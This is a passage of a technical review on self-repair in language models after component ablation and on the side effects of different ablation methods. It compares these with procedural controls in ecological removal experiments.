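Dropout may still make self-repair stronger. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that the repair of head 9.9 grew as GPT-2 small received further training on the name task. It suggests dropout and a growing number of backup heads as causes, without testing either. If this result generalizes, the capacity to compensate within a forward pass can change slowly through training. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout.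 But those models also use separate matrices for reading tokens in and producing logits, whereas GPT-2 uses one matrix for both, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropout.

It is puzzling why a network trained without dropout would learn to withstand damage that never occurs in use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that can work without it.

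### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a small part of what a model reads. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one head at a time on the kind of mixed text used for training. For Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, they used a million tokens. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

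where the logit is that of the token that actually comes next. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Resample ablation with unrelated text brings the direct effect to about zero, a change of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In the notation used earlier, c is 0.5, the observed loss is 0.2 and r is 0.3, but c here covers only the head's direct contribution. Many heads also supply information that later heads use. If a later head needs this head's information to add another 0.3 to the logit, and backups add 0.6 when the first head is ablated, the logit changes by −0.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = −0.2. The formula again gives 0.3, although the backups added 0.6, because it measures repair minus any damage to later components. When the damage is greater than the repair, the result is negative, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage.

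"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports self-repair after ablation of many later heads in Pythia-1B, and in models of several sizes from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. The repair was usually incomplete, so ablating a head still lowered the correct token's logit a little on average. The amount of repair varied widely between tokens. Some showed hardly any, and on others the later components overcorrected, so the model did better without the head. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the direct effect on a token's logit did not predict how ablation would change that logit.

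An average can hide these differences between tokens. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1 on every token. Ablating it lowers the logit by 1 on half of the tokens and raises it by 0.4 on the other half. The average loss is 0.3, so average repair is 70 per cent, but repair is actually zero on the first half and 140 per cent on the second.

This seems hard to reconcile with the clean linear relationship at layer 23 of the Chinchilla model. Rushing and Nanda expected smaller ablations to give cleaner results, but the results were not cleaner. The factual prompts may partly explain the difference, since they all require the same kind of answer, whereas a head may do different things across a million tokens of mixed text. The two studies together cannot settle the question, because they also used different models and ablated components of different sizes.

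### Rescaling and anti-erasure

Rushing and Nanda noticed repair even in heads of the last layer of Pythia-1B, which have no attention heads or MLPs after them. Only the final normalisation was left to respond. Ablation usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the normalisation divides it by a smaller number, S' instead of S. With no other response,

change in logit = (S/S' − 1) × original logit + (S/S') × change in direct effect.

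Suppose the original logit is 10, a head's direct effect is 0.5, and ablating the head shrinks the stream so that S/S' is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so self-repair is 0.19. The 2 per cent change in scale makes up for more than a third of the head's direct effect because it magnifies everything else that supports the token.

In one head of Pythia-160M, resample ablation shortened the stream in this way on 91 per cent of the tokens where the head mattered most. The researchers estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. The estimate is rough, as they acknowledge. It covers only the 2 per cent of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect, and they had to clip every value to between 0 and 100 per cent because the raw ratios were too extreme to average. They add that the figure could partly mean that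 rescaling exceeds the direct effect in 30 per cent of cases. The 30 per cent is also a share of the direct effect, not of the repair, so if 60 per cent of a head's direct effect is repaired and rescaling supplies 30 points of that, rescaling accounts for half of the repair.

Later measurements suggest that how much rescaling contributes depends heavily on the experiment. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* held the normalisation fixed on the name task, the backup heads kept about 80 per cent of their growth in importance. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they examined in newer models to rescaling. But they mostly altered the true-or-false signal carried by one or two neurons, which does not necessarily shorten the residual stream the way removing a whole head does.

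The other mechanism that Rushing and Nanda identified is a finer-grained version of what the Chinchilla MLPs did. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, which they call erasure, for a net effect of 0.3. Without the early component, the later one has nothing to erase, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. They call this anti-erasure, and found that a few neurons in the last MLP often account for much of it. In Llama-7B, whose last MLP has 11,008 neurons, a single neuron compensated for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in more than 40 per cent of the cases examined.

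The neurons that repair the effect of an ablation vary from one text to the next, so one cannot monitor a fixed list of them. For one head in Pythia-160M, even the most frequent neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on only 16 per cent of the tokens examined. Many other neurons also changed slightly, in directions that largely cancelled out.

Neither mechanism needs to have developed for the purpose of repair. Rushing and Nanda make the same point about the more general iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer treats the residual stream as a draft of the answer and reduces the remaining error. Later heads that can copy the right name would then do so only if an earlier head had not. In support, they report that some heads write less when their own output is fed back into their input, and that on general text the backup name movers sometimes copy names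 without any ablation. But they also noticed that induction heads and the partner heads that attend to the previous token did not seem to be repaired, so the hypothesis may describe only some of what a network does.

### Newer and larger models

Later studies have found related behaviour in newer model families, although they rarely repeat the earlier measurements. Ahmad and colleagues tested whether versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters could judge statements true or false. As they weakened the neurons that carried most of the verdict, many later components shifted towards supporting it. They attribute this shift to a coupling that already operates in the intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* looked for backups to induction heads in eight models outside the GPT-2 family. Adding the heads it identified to an incomplete circuit worked better than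 adding random heads in all eight models, but better than adding each model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a possibly related effect in models without any ablation. It measures the cosine similarity between what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families the similarity averaged about −0.2, which means that, on average, each layer partly reverses what the previous one added. The pattern was absent early in the training of the OLMo models and developed gradually.

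Patrawala and colleagues then varied how much of a layer's contribution reached the next layer, from zero to double the normal amount. The next layer's opposition rose and fell almost in proportion. When they removed the contribution entirely, the similarity became positive, so the next layer wrote partly in the direction of what had been removed. This looks like self-repair, but they warn that it could have a separate cause, and that such extreme changes put the model in states it never normally enters. The pattern is absent in GPT-2, where the backup name movers are well documented, so self-repair can occur without it.

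Their method can detect compensation that the earlier studies would have missed, because it compares what layers write whether or not that affects the logits. They found the pattern mostly in the first two-thirds of each network, whereas self-repair measured through direct effects appears mainly in later layers. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the concentration in later layers is partly a product of the measure, because applying the final matrix directly to a layer's output is less reliable the further that layer is from the end of the network.

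Newer models also suppress correct answers. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) examined models counting the characters in a word. In Qwen2.5-3B, the heads of the final layer took about 9 per cent of the probability away from the right answer on average, and the final MLP took another 8 per cent. If this is anti-erasure, these components should suppress the right answer less when whatever computes the count is ablated, but the experiment did not test that.

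The evidence covers newer models much better than larger ones. Patrawala and colleagues report that their pattern persists across model sizes, but most of their results come from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Ahmad and colleagues' models are about as large as the one McGrath and colleagues used in 2023. We don't yet know how strongly the largest current models compensate for ablation.

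### What partial repair does to a ranking

Researchers often rank components by how much damage ablating them causes and keep those above some cut-off as the circuit. McGrath and colleagues point out that compensation is usually incomplete, so the damage still gives some indication of a component's importance. Whether that is enough for a reliable ranking depends on how evenly the model compensates for the loss of different components.

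If every head recovers the same share, the order does not change, although heads near the cut-off can still drop out. Uneven repair can change the order too, as in this made-up case:

| Head | Direct effect | Share repaired | Loss after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 80% | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 20% | 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0% | 0.1 |

Head A contributes the most but ranks below head B. With a cut-off of 0.3, the circuit would contain only B. In general, if one head has twice the direct effect of another, it ranks lower when the share of its effect left unrepaired is less than half the other head's share.

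Rushing and Nanda think the problem is manageable for finding circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Removing a head with 20 times the typical direct effect still causes twice the typical damage after 90 per cent repair. They expect mistakes mainly among borderline components, and more serious ones on narrow tasks where repair may be complete. Repair is nearly complete on the name task, so someone who judged the three name movers as a group by the damage from removing them would conclude that they hardly matter. McGrath and colleagues add that networks may also be more likely to compensate well for the loss of more important components, which would concentrate the errors at the top of the ranking.

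Backup heads are even harder to find by ablating one head at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested how well single ablations separated the eight backup name movers from the other heads. The ablation score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Removing the name movers first, then ranking the remaining heads by how much their effect grew, raised this to 94 per cent.

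Ablation can also misrepresent the importance of negative heads. On the name task, head 10.7 works against the right answer, so a ranking by damage would put it at the bottom, and a method that looks only for helpful components would leave it out. But on ordinary text, it improves the model's predictions. Head 10.7 also has a backup, head 11.10. When McDougall and colleagues ablated 10.7, 11.10 often suppressed more, because the prediction that 10.7 would have lowered was still there.

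Reporting each head's direct effect alongside the damage from ablating it would reveal many of these cases, since a large direct effect with little damage suggests compensation. This comparison works only for heads that affect the logits directly. Four heads in the name circuit instead act mainly by keeping the name movers' attention off the repeated name. If other heads took over that role after an ablation, both the direct effect and the damage could be small, as they would be for heads that did nothing. To detect this kind of compensation, a researcher would have to measure the name movers' attention as well as the logits.

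## Whether self-repair is a reaction or a coupling already at work

Researchers found the repair described so far by removing components and observing what changed, and their results fit two readings. A backup head might do nothing until the name movers are removed, and then switch on. Or the name movers might always suppress it to some degree, so that ablation only releases it. Which reading is correct affects how much credit a component should get in the intact network, because on the second reading other components were already offsetting part of its work before it was removed.

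### A toy network with two possible rules

Suppose an early unit adds a = 2 to a logit and a later unit adds b, so the logit is a + b. Under a proportional rule, b = 1 − a/2. Under a threshold rule, b stays at 0 until a falls below 0.5, then jumps to 1.

| Value of a | Logit, proportional rule | Logit, threshold rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (intact) | 2 | 2 |
| 1.9 | 1.95 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0 (removed) | 1 | 1 |

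Both rules give the same result for complete removal (c = 2 and r = 1 in the earlier notation), so only a partial reduction can distinguish them. In the intact network, a small cut in a has half as much effect under the proportional rule, because b immediately makes up for the other half.

In the intact network, b is zero under both rules, so a component's small effect before an ablation is not evidence that it was unconnected to the removed component. The backup name movers that score low on single ablations in *Conditional Co-Ablation* could follow either rule.

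### Turning a signal down by degrees

Ahmad and colleagues tried partial reductions in their four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted, and asked the model for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, account for a little over half of the verdict. They set the core to a series of values and described each value v by its dose:

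λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the core's activations on the two statements, and Δ is the core's activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the statement under test. A dose of 1 is the core's natural value, a dose of 0 is the midpoint, where the core no longer separates true from false, and a dose of −1 is the partner's value.

At each dose they measured what units later in the network contributed. They gave a unit the activation it had on the partner statement, in a network altered to match, and recorded how far the margin in favour of the right verdict fell. For doses between 1 and −1, the contributions lay close to a straight line:

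E(λ) = own + γλ

This is called the affine law. The constant "own" is what the unit contributes when the core is at its midpoint, and γ is the strength of its coupling to the core. As the core's signal weakens, a unit with a positive γ (a relay) contributes less, while a unit with a negative γ (a counterweight) contributes more.

For one counterweight in the Mistral model, "own" is about −0.39 and γ about −0.40. This neuron lowers the margin for the right verdict by roughly 0.8 in the intact network, by 0.4 with the core at its midpoint, and by almost nothing with the core fully reversed. These changes would count as compensation in an ablation study, although over nearly all of this range the neuron still lowers the margin, only by less. It begins to raise the margin at about the point of full reversal, and clearly raises it when the core is pushed further. Of the 53 units for which Ahmad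 and colleagues located a change of sign, 32 changed only beyond a full reversal of the core, where the straight-line fit also starts to become less accurate.

They tested 81 later units, mostly single neurons, and report that 68 follow the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. This count does little to distinguish the two readings, because a unit needed only a slope reliably different from zero to be included, and a unit with a threshold can have one too. A line fitted to the toy threshold rule at a = 2, 1 and 0 has a slope of −1/2, the same slope as the proportional rule.

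The better evidence comes from doses of 1/2 and −1/2, which Ahmad and colleagues tested after fixing the lines. The lines predicted the new measurements with a median error of 9 per cent of each unit's range, and explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. A single sharp threshold shared by all the statements would usually have produced larger errors. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the new ones even better, so the true responses are slightly curved. The curvature matters little here, because a smooth curve also means that the unit responds before the core's signal has gone.

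A larger gap in the argument is that the test compared the lines with averages over hundreds of statements, and an average can be smooth even when no single case is. If the toy threshold varied from text to text, spread evenly between 0 and 2, the average of b would be exactly 1 − a/2. Ruling this out would require following single statements through many doses.

Ahmad and colleagues also found the coupling in the weights. Units whose input weights lined up more closely with what the core writes tended to have a larger γ, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. This is good evidence that the response depends on connections the network learned in training. It can't show that the response is proportional, because a unit that switches on when a signal disappears must also read that signal.

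### Ordinary ablations as uncontrolled doses

The dose formula applies to any value that an experimenter might substitute, so every conventional ablation has a dose. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Zero ablation then has a dose of −2 on the true statement, which pushes the neuron well past its usual value for a false statement. On the false statement the dose is 2, which doubles the signal that the experimenter wanted to remove.

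Mean ablation does better on this pair if the average activation is 4, since the dose is then 0. But if the neuron's activations on another pair are 5 and 4.6, the midpoint is 4.8 and the contrast is small, so substituting 4 gives the first statement a dose of −4. The largest dose that Ahmad and colleagues found for mean ablation had a magnitude of 5.1. In resample ablation with statements from the same task, the dose depends on which statement is drawn. A statement of the same kind gives a dose near 1 and changes little, while one of the opposite kind gives a dose near −1 and reverses the signal.

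Some of the apparent noise in self-repair may therefore come from the ablations. Even if a later unit has a fixed coupling to the core, its measured compensation will vary with the dose. This could be one reason McGrath and colleagues needed 15 replacement prompts to get a stable average, though they did not measure doses.

### One explanation or several

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation or to follow simple rules. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the coupling already present in the intact model is such an explanation. They tested the idea in GPT-2 small, where other researchers had already chosen the task and identified the heads. They varied the name signal in two of the name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, and examined the ten later heads in the known circuit.

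Seven of the ten heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Most were backup name movers, but head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had the strongest coupling, seven times the next largest. Two other backups had slopes indistinguishable from zero. The last of the ten, the negative head 11.10, gave a curved response, apparently because 10.7 was absorbing much of the change first. When Ahmad and colleagues set 10.7 together with the name movers, a straight line explained 97 per cent of the variance in 11.10's response, up from 41 per cent.

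This is a fair but small test of the shape of the response. The main experiment is narrower than the general claim, since it covers one true-or-false task and only units whose output weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "fake". A search restricted to such words can't show what proportion of all units are counterweights. The task is also unusually simple, with one signal and two possible values. In ordinary text, a head may write several signals at once, and there is no obvious partner text from which to calculate a dose. Rushing and Nanda found their noise in ordinary text. Ahmad and colleagues accept that some components might be inactive until an ablation, and that finding one would contradict their account.

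A further experiment supports Rushing and Nanda on the number of mechanisms. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed heads that copy the right name in six Pythia models, choosing them so that the lost direct effect was about 0.8 logits each time. They then divided the repair among its sources. Three of the models gave these results, in logits:

| | 410 million parameters | 1 billion | 12 billion |
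|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect removed | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Restored by weaker copy suppression | 0.58 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| Restored by other heads | 0.17 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Restored by MLPs | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.07 |
| Restored by normalisation | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Loss remaining | −0.07 | −0.23 | 0.58 |

The two smaller models did slightly better without the heads. In the smallest, most of the repair came from heads that normally suppress the right name and suppressed it less after the ablation. In the second smallest, the repair came from other heads, mostly from one. The largest model recovered only about a third of the loss.

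Gupta and colleagues also hid the copying heads' output from selected later heads while leaving it in place for everything else. The suppressing heads still reduced their suppression, so they respond directly to what the copying heads write. The backup heads hardly changed, which suggests that they respond to some wider change in the computation.

These results are compatible with a weaker version of the claim by Ahmad and colleagues. Suppressing heads and backups could both have graded responses to a signal already present in the intact network, though in different ways. The affine law describes the form of that response but not its mechanism. The evidence for opposition that exists before ablation is strongest for the suppressing heads, because their negative contribution can be measured in the intact network. It was about 1.1 logits in the smallest Pythia model and 0.2 in the largest,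 which limits how much suppression an ablation can remove.

The two camps report very different shares for normalisation, but they measure different things. Ahmad and colleagues' figure of at most 4.5 per cent is a share of the change in a single neuron's contribution, while Rushing and Nanda's figure of around 30 per cent is a share of a removed head's direct effect. Rescaling acts on the whole logit, so following one neuron at a time misses most of its effect. A 2 per cent increase adds 0.2 to a logit of 10, but changes a neuron's contribution of −1.4 by only about 0.03.

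The interventions also differed, and Ahmad and colleagues say that their low figure does not carry over to deletions. The Pythia experiment used deletion, and normalisation restored between 1 and 15 per cent of the removed direct effect. However, that experiment measured the difference between two names' logits, so anything that rescaling added equally to both cancelled out.

### Release from competition and predation

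Ecologists use the word "release" for an increase that follows the loss of a competitor or predator. The mussels on Paine's shore needed no new ability to spread after he removed the starfish. Starfish had been eating them all along, and the removal ended a loss that was already occurring. The comparison with counterweights is an inference, but the two-consumer model makes it fairly exact. If someone holds the first grazer at a fixed number C1 and lets the rest settle, the second grazer's number is

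C2 = 4.5 − C1/2.

It rises from 3 to 3.5, 4 and 4.5 as C1 falls from 3 to 2, 1 and 0, following a straight line with a slope of −1/2. An ecologist could estimate this line by thinning out the first grazer, then use it to predict the result of complete removal.

Thinning would not always work, because a predator might ignore barnacles until its usual prey became very scarce, much like the threshold unit. The pocket mouse at Portal is a more extreme case, since no amount of thinning could have revealed its response before it arrived. No new components arrive during a forward pass, so every component that will respond to an ablation is already there to test.

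Release also does not guarantee compensation. The second grazer compensates because it eats the same food as the first. The mussels were released too, but they took space from other species instead of clearing it as the starfish had. In a network, a released component repairs an answer only if the change in its output favours that answer.

### Why a network would compensate at all

McGrath and colleagues speculate that training updates sometimes break components, an effect they call "natural dropout". Testing this would require showing that such damage occurs often enough to matter.

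Under the iterative inference hypothesis, which Rushing and Nanda favour for at least some behaviours, the process behind self-repair also runs in an undamaged network. If each layer reduces the error left by earlier ones, a larger error will lead to a larger correction. The proportional rule in the toy network can be read this way, because 1 − a/2 is half the amount by which a falls short of 2. The later unit would respond to an ablation as it does to any weak early prediction.

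Rushing and Nanda report that backup name movers begin copying names when they receive the same input as the name movers. This suggests that both kinds of head respond to a shared signal that a name is needed, which the name movers normally remove. But the test amounts to zeroing every component between the two kinds of head, which is itself a drastic ablation. Some heads write less when they receive their own output, which also fits the hypothesis, but Rushing and Nanda found that others write more.

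Heads that suppress an answer need a different explanation, because the answer may be right. McDougall and colleagues suggest that these heads may reduce overconfidence or correct the model's crude tendency to repeat earlier words. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 turned GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident, although they warn that this could be incidental. Under either explanation, the head is useful when the model runs normally, and self-repair is a by-product.

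Gupta and colleagues propose something similar for the Pythia models. In the four smaller models, the preference for the right name over the other one rises above its final level partway through the network and then falls, whereas in the two largest it peaks at the output. They suggest that smaller models overshoot and rely on suppression to correct the excess, which would leave more suppression for an ablation to release. Overshoot and suppression also developed broadly together during training, but the researchers observed this without intervening. The overshoot disappeared when they compared the right name with the average of the whole vocabulary instead of the other name, so it may be specific to the choice between two names.

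## Side effects of the removal method

The formula used so far, observed change = c − r, assumes that an experimenter can remove a part without doing anything else. Most methods of removal have effects of their own. An ecologist who digs up a plant also loosens the soil, and a researcher who zeroes an attention head gives later layers a value they may never have met in training. If s stands for the damage done by the method itself, then

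observed change = c − r + s.

Díaz, Symstad and colleagues (2003), in *Functional diversity revealed by removal experiments*, similarly divide the outcome of a removal into the effects of losing the organism, the response of the remaining organisms, and the effects of the act of removal. They warn that these last effects can lead to wrong conclusions unless the experiment has adequate controls.

### Disturbed soil and slower water

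Pulling up or poisoning plants can change the soil's physical, chemical and biological properties. According to Díaz and colleagues, this disturbance tends at first to have a larger effect than the absence of the plants, especially in long-established vegetation. Its effects may fade within a few years or remain detectable for decades. Chemicals that kill soil organisms leave breakdown products that alter the nutrients available to plants, and fences that keep out small animals catch debris and seeds.

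The dead roots of removed plants may feed neighbouring plants as they rot, and the extra growth would look like release from competition. McLellan and colleagues (1995), in *On decaying roots, mycorrhizal colonization and the design of removal experiments*, tested for such effects in a glasshouse by sieving the roots out of field soil and then adding them back.

Marine ecologists often use cages to keep predators out. Miller and Gaylord (2007), in *Barriers to Flow*, tested several cage designs on wave-swept shores and found that they slowed the water inside by up to 47 per cent and cut the force of the strongest impacts by more than 40 per cent. Many shore animals arrive as drifting larvae, so slower water can change how many settle, with or without predators.

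A cage can also exclude more species than the experimenter intended. *Impacts of Birds vs. Invertebrate Predators on Rocky Intertidal Community Structure* (2025) describes a way to avoid this with upside-down wire letter baskets. An intact basket keeps out birds but also hinders large starfish, so some baskets had no sides, to let starfish in, and others had no top, to let birds in. The experimenter also removed starfish and whelks by hand from some plots and cleared a strip around those plots to discourage the animals from returning. Combining the two treatments gave plots with both kinds of predator, either kind alone, or neither.

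Small predators are a further complication because they may multiply inside a cage. The increase could come partly from the loss of larger predators, an effect that belongs in r, and partly from the cage's shelter, an effect that belongs in s. *Meso-predators* criticizes numerous exclusion studies for either ignoring these animals or lacking a control for the cage.

### The procedural control

A procedural control applies the disturbance without the removal. In *Interactions between Multiple Recruitment Drivers*, tiles on the seabed had a full cage, half a cage or no cage. Half a cage obstructs the water but lets predators in. The researchers attached lumps of gypsum, which dissolves faster in faster water, to the tiles and found no difference between the three treatments after 48 hours. In *Consumer Depletion Alters Seagrass Resistance to an Invasive Macroalga*, the control cages had side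 openings wide enough for large grazers, and the researchers also measured light, water flow and sediment directly. The control plots at Portal are also fenced, but with larger gates that admit kangaroo rats.

Suppose an open tile collects 100 barnacles, a half-caged tile 115 and a fully caged tile 160. Comparing the full cage with the open tile suggests that predators remove 60 barnacles. Comparing the half cage with the open tile suggests that the cage itself accounts for 15 of that difference, which leaves 45 for the predators.

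This subtraction assumes that half a cage disturbs the water as much as a whole one and that predators treat it like open rock. Miller and Gaylord found that control cages often affected the flow in much the same way as full ones, but they warn that control cages can become "consumer hotels", where predators gather. The extra predators would lower the count on half-caged tiles and make the effect of predation look larger than it is.

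Many ecologists have not used this control. *Platypus predation has differential effects on aquatic invertebrates* (2020) reviewed experiments that fenced out land predators and found only two that had used sham fences. The rest compared fenced plots with open ones.

### What each ablation puts in

Removing a plant can disturb the soil, but the side effects of ablating a network component come from the value inserted in place of its output. If a researcher writes the component's own output back into the forward pass, the result stays the same apart from rounding errors. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of what the component's output conveyed about the text. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement, which may make the model process the text as if it were a different text or give later layers a combination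 of signals that never occurred in training.

A simple case shows how much the choice of value can matter. Suppose a component outputs a single number, A(x) on text x, which the network adds to its final result. Across texts this number has mean μ and variance σ². Let the damage be the squared change in the result, averaged over texts:

| Method | Value inserted | Average damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | σ² + μ² |
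| Mean ablation | μ | σ² |
| Resample ablation | A(x′), from a random other text x′ | 2σ² |
| Peak ablation | p, the component's most common value | σ² + (μ − p)² |
| Optimal ablation | a*, the constant that does least damage | σ² |

All five methods delete the same information, which accounts for σ² of the measured effect. Zero ablation adds μ² because it also removes the component's average output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes this distinction for attention heads. Resampling adds another σ² because the new value carries information about the wrong text.

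In this example the mean is also the optimal value, but it need not be in real networks, which are not linear. If a neuron outputs −1 and 1 equally often and nothing else, its mean is zero, which later layers never receive. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) proposed peak ablation for cases like this in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. It sorts a neuron's outputs into narrow bins and inserts the centre of the fullest bin, on the theory that each neuron has a resting value that later layers are adapted to.

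They tested peak ablation on randomly chosen neurons inside the attention heads of four models. With half of these neurons ablated, Mistral 7B's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1 per cent to 51.3 with peak ablation, 49.7 with mean ablation and 48.0 with zero ablation. Resampling reduced it to between 18 and 27 per cent, but this was a harsh version that took replacement values from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text. Peak ablation did not always preserve performance best. Peak, mean and zero ablation did about equally well in an image model, and zero ablation did better than peak ablation in RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, once 90 per cent of the neurons were ablated. Most of the neurons they examined have activations centred on zero, which explains why these three methods often give similar results.

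Optimal ablation searches for the best value directly:

a* = the a that minimises E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the intact model's prediction, M(x, a) is its prediction with the component held at a, L measures how far apart the two predictions are, and E is the average over texts. No formula gives a* in general, so researchers start from the mean and adjust the value by gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train networks. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, allows up to 1,000 steps.

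Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen without regard to the text can do less damage on average than the optimal constant, a*. A randomly drawn value does the average damage of many constants, which cannot be less than the damage done by the best one. Since a* carries no information about the text, they attribute any extra damage from the other methods to spoofing. On the name task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median component did 11 per cent of the damage of zero ablation, 33 per cent of that of mean ablation and 18 per cent of that of resampling. By this measure, about 89 per cent of the damage from zero ablation of a typical component is a side effect.

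The choice of removal method also changes how components rank in importance. Li and Janson compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names, and so disturbs little else. The correlation with the counterfactual ranking was 0.59 for zero ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation. The method also affects how good a circuit appears. When they kept 1,000 connections and ablated all the others, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 62 per cent lower than under mean ablation and 88 per cent lower than under resampling.

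Optimal ablation has its own bias. Later components can still respond to the ablation, so a search for the least harmful value will favour values to which they respond well. The search reduces s, but it may do so partly by maximising r. Optimal ablation therefore suits Li and Janson's question of how well the model could have done without the component, but it is less suitable for finding out how much the component was contributing.

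### Neurons that matter to one method and not another

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, from November 2026, shows how much results can differ between two methods. Its first experiment gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, ten questions about capital cities with two options each. The author picked 12 neurons for their large effects under zero ablation and measured the margin between the logits of the right and wrong options. Zeroing all 12 cut the margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers barely changed it. The effects of the individual neurons added up almost exactly to the effect of the group, and zeroing the same group cut the margin by 24 per cent on ten new questions.

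The author then replaced the 12 neurons' outputs with those from other capital questions, and the margin barely changed, whether or not the other question had the same correct option. The neurons' outputs were nearly constant, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation from the mean of 0.12. If we use these figures as μ and σ in the table above, zero ablation does more than 200 times as much damage as resampling. This is only a rough estimate because the experiment did not measure squared changes.

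Both results are correct. The model does worse when these neurons output zero, but there is no sign that they convey which city is the capital. Zero ablation alone could easily have led someone to conclude that the neurons store facts about capitals. It also can't show whether the model does worse because it depends on the neurons' usual signal or because zero is an unusual output for them.

Zeroing a component can also do less damage than swapping it. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, compared the two methods in GPT-2 small, using prompts about facts. For each swap they chose a donor prompt on which the model had a similar margin. They ranked 24 components, the attention layer and the MLP in each of the 12 layers. The first MLP ranked ninth by zero ablation but first by their swap-based measure, and swapping it did 2.3 times as much damage as zeroing it. In one case, where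 the prompt was "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" and the donor prompt asked where the Cologne Carnival can be found, the swap moved the right answer from first place to 95th.

They varied what the two prompts had in common to find out what the MLP conveyed. On their scale, the damage was 0.214 when the prompts differed in both subject and relation (the kind of fact asked for), 0.172 when they shared a subject, and 0.081 when they shared a relation. The MLP therefore seems to convey mostly the relation. Zeroing removes that information, which does less harm than replacing it with the wrong relation.

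The two methods often agree, though. The table suggests that zero and mean ablation are nearly the same when a component's mean output is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) supports this. The accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or more in five models with mean activations near zero, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, where the means are often well away from zero. Researchers could check the means to judge how much the choice of method matters.

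The removal method can matter even for tools that never ablate anything. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) evaluated methods that estimate importance from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. The methods that did well when the test swapped activations did much worse when it set them to zero.

### Editing weights and patching activations

Researchers can also remove a signal permanently by editing the weights. Suppose an attention head has an internal activation a(x) and an output matrix W, so that it writes W·a(x) into the residual stream. To delete the direction of a unit vector u, the researcher replaces W with W(I − uuᵀ). This removes only Wu multiplied by the amount of u in a(x) from the head's output.

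Editing the weights to remove a signal can give a different result from patching. Khemais trained small transformers to look up the value paired with a key, with a marker showing whether the key was disguised. In one model, patching a single MLP with its output from the other format (disguised or undisguised) changed the answer in 85 per cent of cases, but editing the weights to remove the signal still left 57 per cent of the answers correct.

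Khemais proves that editing a head's weights has the same effect as editing its activations, so the choice between them does not cause the side effects. If a researcher subtracts the same term from the head's output during the forward pass instead of editing the weights, every later value in the network is identical. The weight edit changes W, which the network applies after computing a(x), so both methods add the same vector to the residual stream. In the trained networks, the results differed by less than 0.00001 logits.

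The conclusions differ because the two interventions insert different values, or different doses in Ahmad and colleagues' terms, as they did for the two heads that determined the choice between "yes" and "no". The weight edit sets the signal to zero, and the patch sets it to its value on another text.

The proof covers one component at a time. If a researcher edits a head and the MLP in the same layer, the MLP also receives a changed input, so the researcher can't predict the result from the MLP's output in the intact network. Khemais tested 39 sets of edits and found that predictions that ignored this interaction were correct less often when the interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83).

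### Sham removals in a network

One possible procedural control is to ablate the same number of randomly chosen components from the same layers, using the same method. This tests whether any removal of that size would have done similar damage. Díaz and colleagues describe a similar comparison in ecology, in which removing the rarest species from a mountain meadow left it more open to invasion by an exotic plant than removing the same weight of the most common species did.

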